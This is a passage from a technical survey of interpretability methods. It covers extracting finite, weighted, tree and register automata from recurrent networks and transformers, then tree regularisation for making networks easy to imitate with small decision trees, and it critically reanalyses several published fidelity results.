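An automaton consists of an alphabet $\Sigma$, a finite set $Q$ of states, a start state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states and a function $\delta(q, \sigma)$ that gives the next state from the current state $q$ and the next input symbol $\sigma$. For example, two states are enough to recognise binary strings with an even number of 1s. The automaton starts in "even", switches between "even" and "odd" at every 1, stays where it is at every 0, and accepts if it ends in "even". On 1011 it passes through odd, odd, even and odd, so it rejects.

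Like a finite automaton, a recurrent network updates its state as it reads each symbol, but its hidden state can take an astronomical number of values. Extracting an automaton means finding groups of hidden states that can count as one state. Strictly, two hidden states belong together only if the network would give the same label from both for every possible continuation of the sequence. Nobody can test every continuation, so every method relies on a substitute.

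### Clustering the hidden states

The older methods assume that hidden states lying close together behave alike. A typical version has five steps:

1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group the recorded states into clusters, for instance with K-means.
3. For each cluster and each symbol, count which cluster the network moves to next.
4. Keep the most frequent destination, and label each cluster by the network's usual decision there.
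5. Minimise the result by merging states that no continuation can tell apart.

Suppose the network moves from cluster 4 to cluster 7 in 970 of 1,000 recorded cases where the next symbol is 0, and to cluster 2 in the other 30. The automaton will always go to cluster 7, so it will be wrong in 3% of these cases. Errors like this accumulate over a string. If each step were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the automaton would follow the network through all of a 50-symbol string only 22% of the time.

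A standard procedure for the last step starts with two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. It splits a group whenever some symbol takes two of its states to different groups, and stops when no group can be split this way. Each group then becomes one state.

The clustering is the weak point. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried Omlin and Giles's 1996 method, which divides the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals. With two intervals for each of 50 numbers, there are $2^{50}$ cells, about a quadrillion. After 1,000 seconds the extraction was still incomplete, and the automata often had more than 60,000 states. K-means gives far fewer states, but the builder has to choose how many in advance. Too few clusters merge hidden states that behave differently, and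 neither method can detect or correct this.

Kolen (1993) raised a more basic objection in *Fool's Gold*, that the states may come from how the observer divides up the network rather than from the network itself. Clustering returns a finite number of states even when no finite number can describe the behaviour. Suppose a network checks brackets by counting how many are still open, so that its hidden state is in effect a number with no upper limit. Four clusters might correspond to counts of 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more". A closing bracket read in the last cluster should lead to the cluster for 2 if the count was 3, and back to the same cluster if it was higher. The automaton can have only one of these transitions, so its last state doesn't match the network's behaviour.

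Hidden states that are close together may also behave differently. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)* attributes to Omlin and Giles the assumption that a small change in the current state causes only a small change in the next one. Even if that holds for a single step, small differences can grow over several steps. If each symbol doubles the distance between two hidden states, a gap of 0.001 becomes 0.512 after nine symbols. A builder can test for this by running the network from several hidden states in one cluster on the same random continuations and checking whether the labels match.

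### Learning an automaton from queries

Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an automaton from a teacher that can answer two kinds of query, without needing hidden states. A membership query tests whether the teacher accepts a given string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton agrees with the teacher on every string. If it does not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

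L* keeps a table whose rows are strings and whose columns are endings to add to them. Each cell holds the teacher's label for the row's string followed by the column's ending. Two strings with different rows must lead to different states, because some ending separates them. Here is the whole process for strings with an even number of 1s:

1. The table starts with the empty string as its only row and the empty ending as its only column. The teacher accepts the empty string, so L* creates an accepting state, A.
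2. L* extends the empty string by each symbol. The teacher accepts 0, which matches A. It rejects 1, which matches no existing state, so L* creates a rejecting state, B.
3. L* extends 1 by each symbol. The teacher rejects 10, which matches B, and accepts 11, which matches A.
4. Every state now has a destination for every symbol. L* proposes an automaton that switches between A and B at every 1 and stays put at every 0. The teacher confirms it.

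This took five membership queries and one equivalence query. A slightly harder language shows what counterexamples are for. Suppose the teacher accepts a string if its number of 1s is divisible by three. The same steps produce an accepting state for the empty string and a rejecting state for 1, but 11 is also rejected, so L* wrongly treats it as equivalent to 1. The proposed automaton then rejects 111, which the teacher accepts. From this counterexample L* derives a new ending to test, the single symbol 1, and the table becomes:

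| String | Nothing added | 1 added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | accept | reject | A |
| 1 | reject | reject | B |
| 11 | reject | accept | C |
| 0 | accept | reject | A |
| 10 | reject | reject | B |
| 110 | reject | accept | C |
| 111 | accept | reject | A |

The new column separates 11 from 1, and the resulting three-state automaton is correct.

If a finite automaton describes the teacher exactly, L* finds the smallest such automaton in time polynomial in its number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that finding the smallest automaton for a fixed list of labelled strings is NP-hard, so being able to choose queries makes a large difference.

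L* also overcomes part of Kolen's objection. It separates two states only when the network has labelled two actual strings differently, so every distinction it draws is one the network makes. It can still produce a finite automaton for a network that no finite automaton describes.

### A substitute for the equivalence answer

A network can answer a membership query by classifying the string, but it cannot answer an equivalence query. One substitute is testing random strings, which gives a statistical guarantee but may take very long to find a rare disagreement. Weiss and colleagues instead compare L*'s proposed automaton with a second automaton, built by clustering the network's hidden states. If the two automata classify any string differently, at least one of them must disagree with the network on that string.

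The method explores both automata in parallel, from short strings to longer ones, and checks for two kinds of conflict. The simpler kind is a string that the network and the proposed automaton label differently. The method returns any such string directly to L* as a counterexample.

The other kind arises when two strings reach the same cluster but different states of the proposed automaton. Suppose the network checks brackets, and "(" and "((" share a cluster. L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so some ending must be accepted from one of the two states and rejected from the other. Here ")" is such an ending, because the automaton accepts "()" and rejects "(()". The clustering implies that "()" and "(()" have the same label, so the method runs the network on both. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either string, that string is a counterexample for L*. Otherwise, the cluster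 is too coarse, and the method splits it with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary with the widest possible margin.

The clustering can therefore start very coarse, with all hidden states in one group. Weiss and colleagues make the first split aggressive, along up to ten dimensions of the hidden state, because otherwise the search tends to end too early. Each later split adds one cluster. If the two automata have not converged within a time limit, the method returns the latest proposal from L*.

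Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because the network has classified it. But the two automata can agree and both differ from the network. This happened in at least one of 54 tests on randomly generated languages, when the search accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

### Networks with perfect scores and wrong rules

The standard test languages are the seven Tomita grammars, simple rules about strings of 0s and 1s such as "no three 0s in a row". Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, on each one and recovered the correct automaton every time in under two seconds. In the 54 tests on random languages, 36 extractions recovered exactly the language the network had trained on.

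Balanced brackets are a harder case, since no finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on strings of brackets and letters, each to 100% accuracy on about 44,600 examples. They then ran L* for up to 400 seconds with each method of finding counterexamples. They measured fidelity on the training strings.

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Fidelity | Depth of nesting handled correctly |
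|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Comparison with clusters | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Comparison with clusters | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Random strings seldom contain deeply nested brackets, so testing on them rarely reveals that an automaton mishandles deep nesting. Each counterexample found using the clusters as a guide let L* learn one more level of nesting. Plain K-means clustering with up to 100 clusters produced automata that only roughly handled nesting of depth 3 and accepted some unbalanced strings.

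One of the GRU's last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, which showed that it had not learned the rule even though it made no mistakes on its training data. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses did worse, despite scoring 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds.

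The test set could not have helped much, because it came from the same generator as the training data. Its negative examples were random or slightly damaged addresses, and the network had evidently learned features that separate those from real ones.

These counterexamples may be more useful to an auditor than the automaton. On the email network, after 178 seconds L* had built an automaton with 134 states, which did barely better than guessing on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. A large, growing automaton for a task with a simple rule is a warning that the network may not have learned that rule, but it does not explain what the network does instead.

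### Why no method can check equivalence in general

A better search could find more counterexamples, but no algorithm can answer every equivalence query correctly for idealised networks that compute with unlimited precision. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves this for queries that compare two recurrent networks that assign probabilities to strings. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves it for queries that compare one such network with a probabilistic automaton, even when the network has only one hidden layer.

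The proofs use the fact that an idealised network can simulate any computer program, one step per symbol. Such a network can give the string a probability of one half of ending at each step until the program halts, and a different probability afterwards. An automaton with one state can also give one half at every step. The network and the automaton agree on all strings exactly when the program never halts, so a general equivalence test would also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

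Limiting the length of the strings makes the question decidable but still very hard. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) shows that checking agreement on all strings up to a given length is EXP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

These theorems do not apply directly to a classifier on a real computer. Its numbers have finite precision, so a complete check is possible in principle, but there are too many possible hidden states to make it practical. The theorems also concern probabilities, and *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* left open whether applying a threshold to those probabilities makes the comparison decidable. In practice, a builder can prove that the network and the automaton disagree by finding one string they classify differently,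 but can only estimate their agreement from samples.

### Weighted automata for probabilities

A weighted automaton, unlike an ordinary one, can reproduce soft labels, because it spreads its weight over several states at once. Ferreira, Batz and Silva (2026), in *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata*, give the standard definition. A row vector $\iota$ holds the initial weight of each state, a matrix $M_a$ redistributes the weights when the automaton reads symbol $a$, and a column vector $\lambda$ converts the final weights into one number:

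$$A(a_1 a_2 \dots a_n) = \iota \, M_{a_1} M_{a_2} \cdots M_{a_n} \, \lambda$$

A surrogate for a review classifier might have two states, "neutral" and "negative", and start with all its weight on "neutral". The word "bad" moves 80% of the weight on "neutral" to "negative" and leaves the rest in place. The probability of a negative label is 0.1 times the final weight on "neutral" plus 0.9 times the final weight on "negative". After one "bad", this is $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.74$. A second "bad" leaves 0.04 on "neutral" and raises the probability to about 0.87.

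The extra power makes these automata harder to read, because no single path through the states accounts for the result. General methods for learning them may also return weights that are not valid probabilities. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) avoid both problems by adapting L* so that every string leads to one state and each state holds a probability distribution over the next symbol. Their automata can represent more than n-gram models, which predict the next symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones.

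### Extraction from transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that it updates symbol by symbol, so it is less obvious what to cluster. Adriaensen and Maene use the vector from which the transformer computes its output. To see how a new symbol changes this vector, they run the transformer again on the longer string. They otherwise follow the method of Weiss and colleagues, but extract Moore machines, automata that can give each state any label instead of just "accept" or "reject".

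Small one-layer transformers were trained on strings of 32 symbols from seven simple languages, and fidelity was measured on the last ten positions of strings of 100 symbols. Fidelity was at least 95% on five of the languages. On parity, where the transformer has to track whether the number of 1s is odd, it was 49.6%, no better than guessing.

Yet in two of the three parity runs, the search finished within a quarter of a second, having explored only short strings, on which the transformer was right. On long strings the transformer failed, and the extracted machine did not reproduce its errors. Users of such a method should therefore measure fidelity separately for each range of string lengths that the classifier will receive.

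Adriaensen and Maene also used extraction to examine how researchers train and evaluate these models. Transformers that saw only valid strings did not learn the "garbage" state, which a correct automaton enters once no continuation can make the string valid. A transformer could also learn the wrong language and still get a perfect score on a common measure of success, which checks only whether a model accepts the valid strings.

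Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, take a detour. They first train a recurrent network to imitate both the labels and the final vector of a BERT-type transformer, and then extract an automaton from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene consider the detour unnecessary and object that the states then belong to the imitator. Some of the results are:

| Language | Transformer accuracy | Recurrent network's agreement with transformer | Automaton's fidelity to transformer |
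|---|---|---|---|
| No three 0s in a row | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets up to depth 4 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Even number of 0s and of 1s | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Binary multiples of 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

On Parity, the automaton matches the transformer almost perfectly, although the transformer failed to learn the language. If all three figures come from the same strings, the automaton can agree with the recurrent network on at most 50.3% of them, even though it was extracted from that network. A likely explanation is that the transformer and the automaton both gave nearly every string the same label. Comparing fidelity with the majority baseline would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues compare it only with random guessing. Without that baseline, it is also hard to judge the fidelity scores of 69% and 76% on the other languages that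 the transformer failed to learn.

Where the transformers had not learned the rule, the automata had around 30 states, although three are enough to recognise binary multiples of 3. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that the transformers had memorised long patterns.

### Large alphabets and nested structure

L* needs at least one membership query for every combination of state, symbol and ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, ten states and ten endings, that is five million queries. Sensor readings are harder to handle because they have no finite alphabet.

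Lattice automata deal with this by putting ranges on the transitions, such as "any number from 0 to 10". *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) describes how to learn them from recorded runs of a network. The method arranges the runs in a tree, with one branch for each class of input, and stores the range of hidden states seen at each node. It then merges nodes whose hidden states point in similar directions, but never an accepting node with a rejecting one.

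The automata extracted for seven languages of decimal numbers, modelled on the Tomita grammars, had one to four states and reached 100% fidelity. These corrected results replace those in the original workshop version. The languages were easy in that only whether a number was negative mattered, so the alphabet in effect had two symbols. The builders also supplied that division in advance, whereas with real sensor data, much of the work would be finding the right ranges.

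Nested structure needs another extension, because an ordinary automaton can follow brackets only to a fixed depth. A tree automaton works directly on the nesting, starting with the innermost parts. It computes the state of each bracket pair from the states of the pair's contents and of what follows the pair, so a few rules can cover any depth.

An earlier method for extracting such automata needed access to a recurrent network's hidden state and queried the network only on well-formed strings. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026), presented in October 2026 as work in progress, removes both restrictions by sampling random trees and using only the network's accept-or-reject output. The method therefore also works on transformers.

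They applied it to a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets. With queries limited to well-formed strings, L* for trees returned the correct two-rule grammar. With unbalanced strings included, the transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 that the algorithm tried. The transformer had clearly not learned to balance brackets, although this proportion is not an error rate, because the algorithm favours regions where it has already found unexpected results. When queries were limited to well-formed strings in another test, the algorithm extracted an apparently correct grammar even from a program that accepted every string. A surrogate extracted using only valid inputs therefore cannot show how the teacher handles invalid ones.

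### Register automata for numeric sequences

Ranges don't help when a rule compares one reading with another. To check that a series keeps rising, an automaton has to store the previous reading, but a finite set of states cannot store an arbitrary number. A register automaton adds a few memory cells, called registers. Each transition has a condition that compares the new reading with the registers or with constants, and an instruction for updating the registers.

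One register is enough to check that a sequence is strictly increasing. The automaton stores the first reading and compares each later reading with the stored one. If the new reading is larger, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the automaton rejects the sequence. For example, it accepts 2, 3, 7 and rejects 2, 5, 4. The rule works for readings of any size without dividing them into ranges.

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example from share trading, a hand-built automaton that detects "higher highs and higher lows". Its three registers store the last trough, the last peak and the previous price. In the series 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8, the peaks (5 and 9) and the troughs (−1, 3 and 6) both rise, so the automaton accepts the series. It would have rejected the series if the price had fallen below the last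 confirmed trough.

To learn such automata, Hong and colleagues fix the number of states and registers and search by simulated annealing. The search starts from some automaton and changes it at random, for example by redrawing the transitions out of one state or switching a state between accepting and rejecting. It scores each version by the share of 738 labelled sequences that it classifies correctly. A change that does not lower the score always stays. A change that lowers it by $d$ stays with probability

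$$e^{-d/T}$$

where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls as the search proceeds. At $T = 0.1$, a loss of two percentage points survives 82% of the time, and at $T = 0.005$ only 2% of the time. Early on, the search can therefore escape from a mediocre automaton that no single change would improve. When $T$ becomes tiny, after about 2,300 steps, it returns to its starting value of 1.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on 18 artificial languages and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They turned each image into a sequence by averaging the brightness of each row, and the task was to tell the digit 1 from all others.

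| Task | LSTM | Transformer | Register automaton | States | Registers | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly increasing | 99.80% | 99.65% | 100.00% | 2 | 1 | 2 s |
| Single peak | 100.00% | 99.35% | 100.00% | 4 | 1 | 354 s |
| Higher highs and lows | 99.65% | 99.80% | 99.90% | 5 | 2 | 544 s |
| Two-parity language | 100.00% | 100.00% | 79.00% | 4 | 1 | 753 s |
| MNIST, 1 against the rest | 98.63% | 98.50% | 95.37% | 4 | 1 | 832 s |

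These percentages, including the 95.37%, measure accuracy, not fidelity (agreement with the network). Hong and colleagues call the measure "balanced test accuracy", apply it to the networks too, and use it to establish whether small automata for these languages exist.

If all models were tested on the same inputs, the inequality linking accuracy and fidelity still gives a good estimate of how often the automaton and the network agree. On MNIST, the automaton must match the LSTM on 94.0% to 96.7% of the images. On the two-parity language, both networks are always right, so the automaton's fidelity equals its accuracy, 79%.

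That language consists of strings of *a* and *b* that begin with *a* and contain an even number of each. The low score was due to the search rather than a limitation of register automata. A different learner, which encodes the problem as logical constraints for a solver, found an automaton of the same size (four states and one register) that scored 100%, and took 82 seconds instead of 753. An L*-style learner that could query the true language also reached 100%, in four seconds.

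Parity is a bad fit for a search that improves a score step by step. An automaton that tracks only the *a*s would accept every valid string. If the three kinds of invalid string (odd *a*s, odd *b*s, or both) were equally common, it would also reject two thirds of them and score about 83%. The search would then have to build everything needed to track the *b*s before the score rose further. The 79% is therefore no better than the score an automaton could get by learning half the rule.

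Neither of the other two learners could learn any of the three two-register trading patterns, and the L*-style learner could not run on MNIST because it had no true language to query there. A builder can try more than one learner and keep whichever automaton agrees best with the network on fresh data.

The MNIST result is impressive for a four-state automaton, but the task is easier than it sounds because a handwritten 1 usually has less ink than other digits, and row averages preserve that difference. A single threshold on total brightness would be a useful baseline.

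Hong and colleagues measured agreement with the networks in a separate experiment. For each candidate automaton, they drew 600 fresh inputs and allowed at most 30 disagreements, which supports a statistical guarantee of at least 90% fidelity on inputs from the same source. They also looked for small changes to an input that would flip the automaton's label. If the change also flipped the network's label, they ended the run and reported the network as not robust. If it flipped only the automaton's label, they added the changed input as a new training example.

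Of 190 runs, 38 ended with an accepted automaton. These automata matched their networks on at least 95.2% of the fresh inputs, with a median of 99.6%. The minimum is not very informative because the rule already required 95%. The fidelity figures exclude the other 152 runs, of which 142 ended because the network was not robust and ten were inconclusive.

No automaton for the two-parity language was accepted. Nine of its ten runs ended with a small change that flipped the network's label. Some of these flips were correct, because replacing one *a* with a *b* changes both counts and makes a valid string invalid.

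## Training the network so that a small tree can follow it

The trees, scorecards and automata described so far all imitate a network that has already been trained. Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting the gold labels, so its decisions may be too intricate for any small model to reproduce. But many settings of the weights usually give about the same accuracy, and some may be much easier to imitate. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) proposed looking for these during training by penalising the network for being hard to copy with a small decision tree. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account of this technique, called tree regularisation, in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*.

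### Average path length

The penalty is the average path length, the mean number of tests that the imitating tree applies to an input before reaching a leaf. To compute it, the program runs the network on a set of reference inputs, grows a tree on the network's labels and counts the tests on each input's path:

$$\Omega(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PathLength}(\text{tree}_\theta, x_n)$$

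Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights and $\text{tree}_\theta$ for the tree grown on its labels. One published tree has three tests. Of 5,000 inputs, it labels 2,546 after one test, 1,744 after two and 710 after three, so its average path length is 1.63.

A long branch that few inputs reach adds little to this average, so the network can still handle rare cases in a complicated way. Wu and colleagues also tried penalising the total number of nodes. This worked worse on four tabular datasets, and a stronger penalty tended to turn an accurate, complicated network into a trivial one without producing networks of intermediate complexity.

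For a recurrent network that makes a prediction at every step $t$ of every sequence $n$, training minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_n} L(y_{nt}, \hat{y}_{nt}) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the usual loss for predicting $\hat{y}_{nt}$ when the gold label is $y_{nt}$. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. If $\lambda$ is very large, the network gives every input the same label, and a tree with no tests copies it perfectly.

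### Predicting the penalty with a second network

Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The average path length gives no such direction because a tiny change to one weight almost never changes any of the network's labels, so the tree stays the same and the gradient is zero. When a label does change, the path length can jump.

Wu and colleagues get around this with a small auxiliary network $\hat{\Omega}$, which takes the main network's weights as input and predicts the average path length. (They call it a surrogate, but it has nothing to do with the transparent model that people read.) Its output changes smoothly with the weights, so it supplies a gradient. Training goes as follows:

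1. Train the main network for a while and save its weights after each step.
2. For each saved set of weights $\theta_j$, grow a tree on the network's labels and measure the true path length $\Omega(\theta_j)$.
3. Fit the auxiliary network's own weights $\xi$ to these pairs by minimising $\sum_j \big(\Omega(\theta_j) - \hat{\Omega}(\theta_j, \xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon \lVert \xi \rVert^2$, where the last term discourages overfitting.
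4. Continue training the main network, with $\hat{\Omega}$ in place of $\Omega$ in the loss.
5. Return to step 2 at regular intervals, keeping only recent weights.
6. At the end, grow a final tree on the network's labels. This is the surrogate.

Step 3 is the weak point because a GRU with 100 hidden units and 35 inputs has about 41,000 weights, and the auxiliary network learned from sets of only about 100 examples. At best, it is accurate only near the main network's recent weights. Wu and colleagues added random mixtures of recent weights as extra examples, which cut the auxiliary network's mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015 in one test. Fixing the random seed of the tree-growing program also helped, because otherwise the same network could produce trees of different sizes.

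### A tree that sees one step at a time

The first test on sequences used 100 artificial ones, each with 50 steps and 14 yes/no features per step. A process with five hidden states generated the first seven features, and an unrelated process generated the other seven as noise. A step was positive if the first process was in its first state and feature 1 was on.

With a weak penalty, the imitating tree had nine tests, three of them on noise features, and an average path length of 2.96. A strong penalty produced the three-test tree from the example above, which labels a step positive if features 1 and 4 are on and feature 5 is off.

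Wu and colleagues say that this tree recovers the true rule, but it misses about half of the positive steps. In the first state, feature 4 is on only half the time, and when it is off, the other features of that step can't reliably identify the state. Earlier steps could help, but the tree never receives them because its 5,000 inputs are single steps cut from the 100 sequences.

The penalty discourages the network from using its memory, which limits the method for sequences in general. If a label depends on earlier steps, it appears partly random when the tree's features cover only the current step, and the tree needs more tests to fit it. A builder could add summaries of earlier steps to the tree's features, but people reading the tree would then have more features to understand.

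The result was fairly stable across ten runs with a strong penalty. Seven gave the same tree, and two gave that tree with two extra tests. Wu and colleagues describe the tenth tree as similar, but in the published diagram it starts with a noise feature and never tests feature 1.

### Sepsis, HIV and speech

The main comparison was with L1 and L2 penalties, two standard ways of keeping a network's weights few or small. Neither makes a network resemble a tree. A network with small weights may separate two classes with a diagonal line, and a tree that tests one feature at a time needs many splits to approximate that line.

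Wu and colleagues trained GRUs with each penalty at many strengths and compared those whose trees had similar path lengths. They measured predictive quality by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive example above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). On the artificial sequences, tree regularisation reached an AUC of about 0.9 at a path length of 10, while the other penalties needed path lengths above 25 to match it. Tree regularisation also brought gains on real data.

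| Data | Prediction | Path length | Gain in AUC over L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, hourly | Five outcomes, including death and ventilation | 20–30 | 0.05–0.15 |
| 53,236 patients with HIV, every 4–6 months | Dangerously low CD4 cell count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| The same HIV patients | Other outcomes | 20–30 | 0.03–0.09 |
| 6,303 spoken sentences | Whether a sound is a stop, such as "b" or "d" | 20–30 | 0.05–0.15 |

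Many of these gains are for trees too large to follow by hand. Wu and colleagues put the limit for doing so at a path length of about 10, and consider anything beyond 20 extremely laborious if not impossible. For speech, the penalty reduced the path length from 60 to 30 before the network lost too much accuracy. The sepsis results are more useful, because some accurate networks had path lengths of 10 or less. Trees trained directly on the gold labels did not reach the same combination of size and AUC on any task.

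Fidelity on unseen data ranged from 81.4% to 93.4% across the artificial, medical and speech tasks. Wu and colleagues give no majority baselines, but their diagrams of four sepsis trees show how many patient-hours reached each leaf and how the network labelled them. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Outcome | Reported fidelity | Agreement in the published tree | Agreement from always giving one label |
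|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 81.4% | 97.6% | 65.0% |
| Death within 90 days | 88.5% | 97.9% | 93.6% |
| Mechanical ventilation | 90.1% | 98.0% | 85.1% |
| Maximum dose of vasopressors | 92.6% | 99.0% | 98.4% |

The published trees agree with their network much more often than the reported fidelity figures indicate, by up to 16 points. The diagrams probably show training data, but overfitting is unlikely to explain so large a gap because every leaf holds about 1,000 patient-hours or more. The fidelity figures more likely come from networks with a weaker penalty. Either way, the 99.0% for vasopressors is only slightly better than the 98.4% a tree would score by always giving the same answer.

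A clinician who read these trees found it sensible that the ventilation tree relied on measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital was puzzling because it predicted death for some young patients without organ failure and survival for others with it. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue about variables missing from the data. A simpler explanation is that the class names in the diagrams are reversed. As printed, the ventilation tree also predicts no ventilation for the less conscious patients and ventilation for alert ones who need little extra oxygen. Swapping the names makes both trees medically plausible.

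### Adding a hidden Markov model

There is less to explain in a network if a simpler model does part of its work. Wu and colleagues combined a GRU with a hidden Markov model (HMM), which assumes that a sequence moves among a fixed set of unobserved states. The HMM assigns a probability to each transition between states and to each observation a state can produce. At each step, it estimates how likely each state is, and logistic regression turns those estimates into a prediction.

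The GRU learns to correct the errors in the Markov model's prediction, and the path-length penalty applies only to the GRU's output. When the path length is zero, the prediction comes from the Markov model alone. The two parts train together but have separate weights.

For mechanical ventilation, the hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 at a path length of 28, while a GRU alone needed 60. These path lengths are probably totals over the five sepsis outcomes, or roughly 6 and 12 tests per outcome, since the curves for ventilation alone end at about 10 and 12.5. The comparison also leaves out the effort of understanding the Markov model. It had 50 states in this experiment, and a reader has to work out what they mean before the hybrid's short tree is of much use.

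### One tree per region

A single small tree may be too crude for all patients at once. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) divides the inputs into regions chosen in advance, such as hospital wards, and asks the network to be simple within each. If $\Omega_r$ is the average path length in region $r$, the penalty is

$$\Omega_{\text{regional}}(\theta) = \max_r \; \Omega_r(\theta)$$

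With the maximum path length across regions as the penalty, the network can't lower it by simplifying a region that is already simple. Adding up the path lengths would let the network lower the total by giving everyone in one region the same label. In practice, penalising only the most complex region made training swing back and forth between regions, so the method uses sparsemax, a smoother function that spreads the penalty over the few most complex regions and leaves the rest unpenalised. Each region needs its own auxiliary network.

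Wu and colleagues grouped sepsis patients by the severity of their organ failure. The ventilation tree for the mildest group used three tests on oxygen supply and blood oxygen, while the tree for the most severe group used only one, on the patient's level of consciousness. An intensive-care doctor found that these groups matched the way doctors think about patients.

At short path lengths, the regional penalty gave more accurate networks than the global one on all four tabular datasets, and generally on the sepsis and HIV data. Its fidelity averaged 89% over these six datasets, the same as the global penalty's average over its twelve tasks, so there is no sign that using regions makes the tree match the network more closely. The benefit is a more accurate network for a given size of tree. These experiments all used feedforward networks, which have no memory of earlier steps, so the evidence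 for sequences is indirect.

### The remaining 11%

Wu and colleagues do not want perfect fidelity, because a network that always agreed with a small tree would predict no better than the tree. They hope the network uses its extra flexibility on difficult examples. They also point out that a hospital can run both models on each patient and be more careful when the two disagree.

A reader of *one way to think about ml transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked how to interpret the network in the 10–15% of cases where the tree disagrees with it. The respondent conceded that it is hard to see how tree regularisation could help with alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and did not endorse it as a safety strategy.

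The question is serious for hospitals, and Rudin's objection to explaining individual decisions with a surrogate applies here too. If Wu and colleagues are right that the tree and the network disagree on the difficult cases, the tree explains the network's decisions only for the patients doctors were least likely to ask about. For the other patients, the hospital can use the tree only to identify whom to send to a specialist.

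A hospital can check whether the network is worth keeping by counting how often it is right when it disagrees with the tree. At 89% fidelity, the two models disagree on 110 of every 1,000 patients. If the network is right for 80 of the 110, the hospital has a reason to keep it, but if it is right for 55, the tree could make every decision with no loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues compare the AUC of the two models over all patients but don't report this count.

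Raising $\lambda$ reduces disagreements between the tree and the network, but usually lowers the network's accuracy. On two sets of small images, networks with a weak penalty were about as accurate as unpenalised ones. As the penalty grew, their accuracy fell towards that of an ordinary decision tree, which was more than ten percentage points lower. In the sepsis experiments with feedforward networks, the distilled tree and the network became more alike as the penalty increased. At moderate path lengths, the distilled trees predicted better than trees of similar size trained on the gold labels, so the procedure can be worthwhile even for someone who will keep only the tree.

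### Computing costs and later work

On one desktop processor, the penalty raised the time for each pass through the training data from 822 to 2,015 seconds for the sepsis GRU, and from 2,117 to 3,977 seconds for speech. Most of the extra time goes into growing trees and retraining the auxiliary network. Doing both only once every 25 passes reduced the average for speech to 2,191 seconds. In the feedforward experiments, using five regions instead of one global tree raised the time for each round of retraining from 21 to 40 seconds.

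These results date from 2017 to 2021, and nobody seems to have applied the path-length penalty to a transformer since. Size is one obstacle, because the auxiliary network needs an input for every weight in the main network. If its first layer has 25 units, that layer needs about a million weights for the sepsis GRU, but 20 billion for a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning only a small part of the transformer, and giving the auxiliary network just those weights, might avoid the problem.

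The auxiliary network is hard to train even for small networks. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) applies the penalty to a feedforward network that assesses power grid stability, and warns that too few training examples cause severe overfitting and poor estimates of tree depth.

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, avoid the auxiliary network by directly penalising weight matrices that aren't sparse and close to orthogonal. They report smaller trees and higher fidelity than with the other penalties they tested. This penalty has an ordinary gradient, so it should be easier to apply to a large network, but it can't target a particular tree size. For tasks where history matters, *POETREE* (2022) trains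 a recurrent decision tree without a teacher. The tree carries information from one step to the next, but some training runs failed to improve from their starting point.

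## Measuring fidelity so that the number means something

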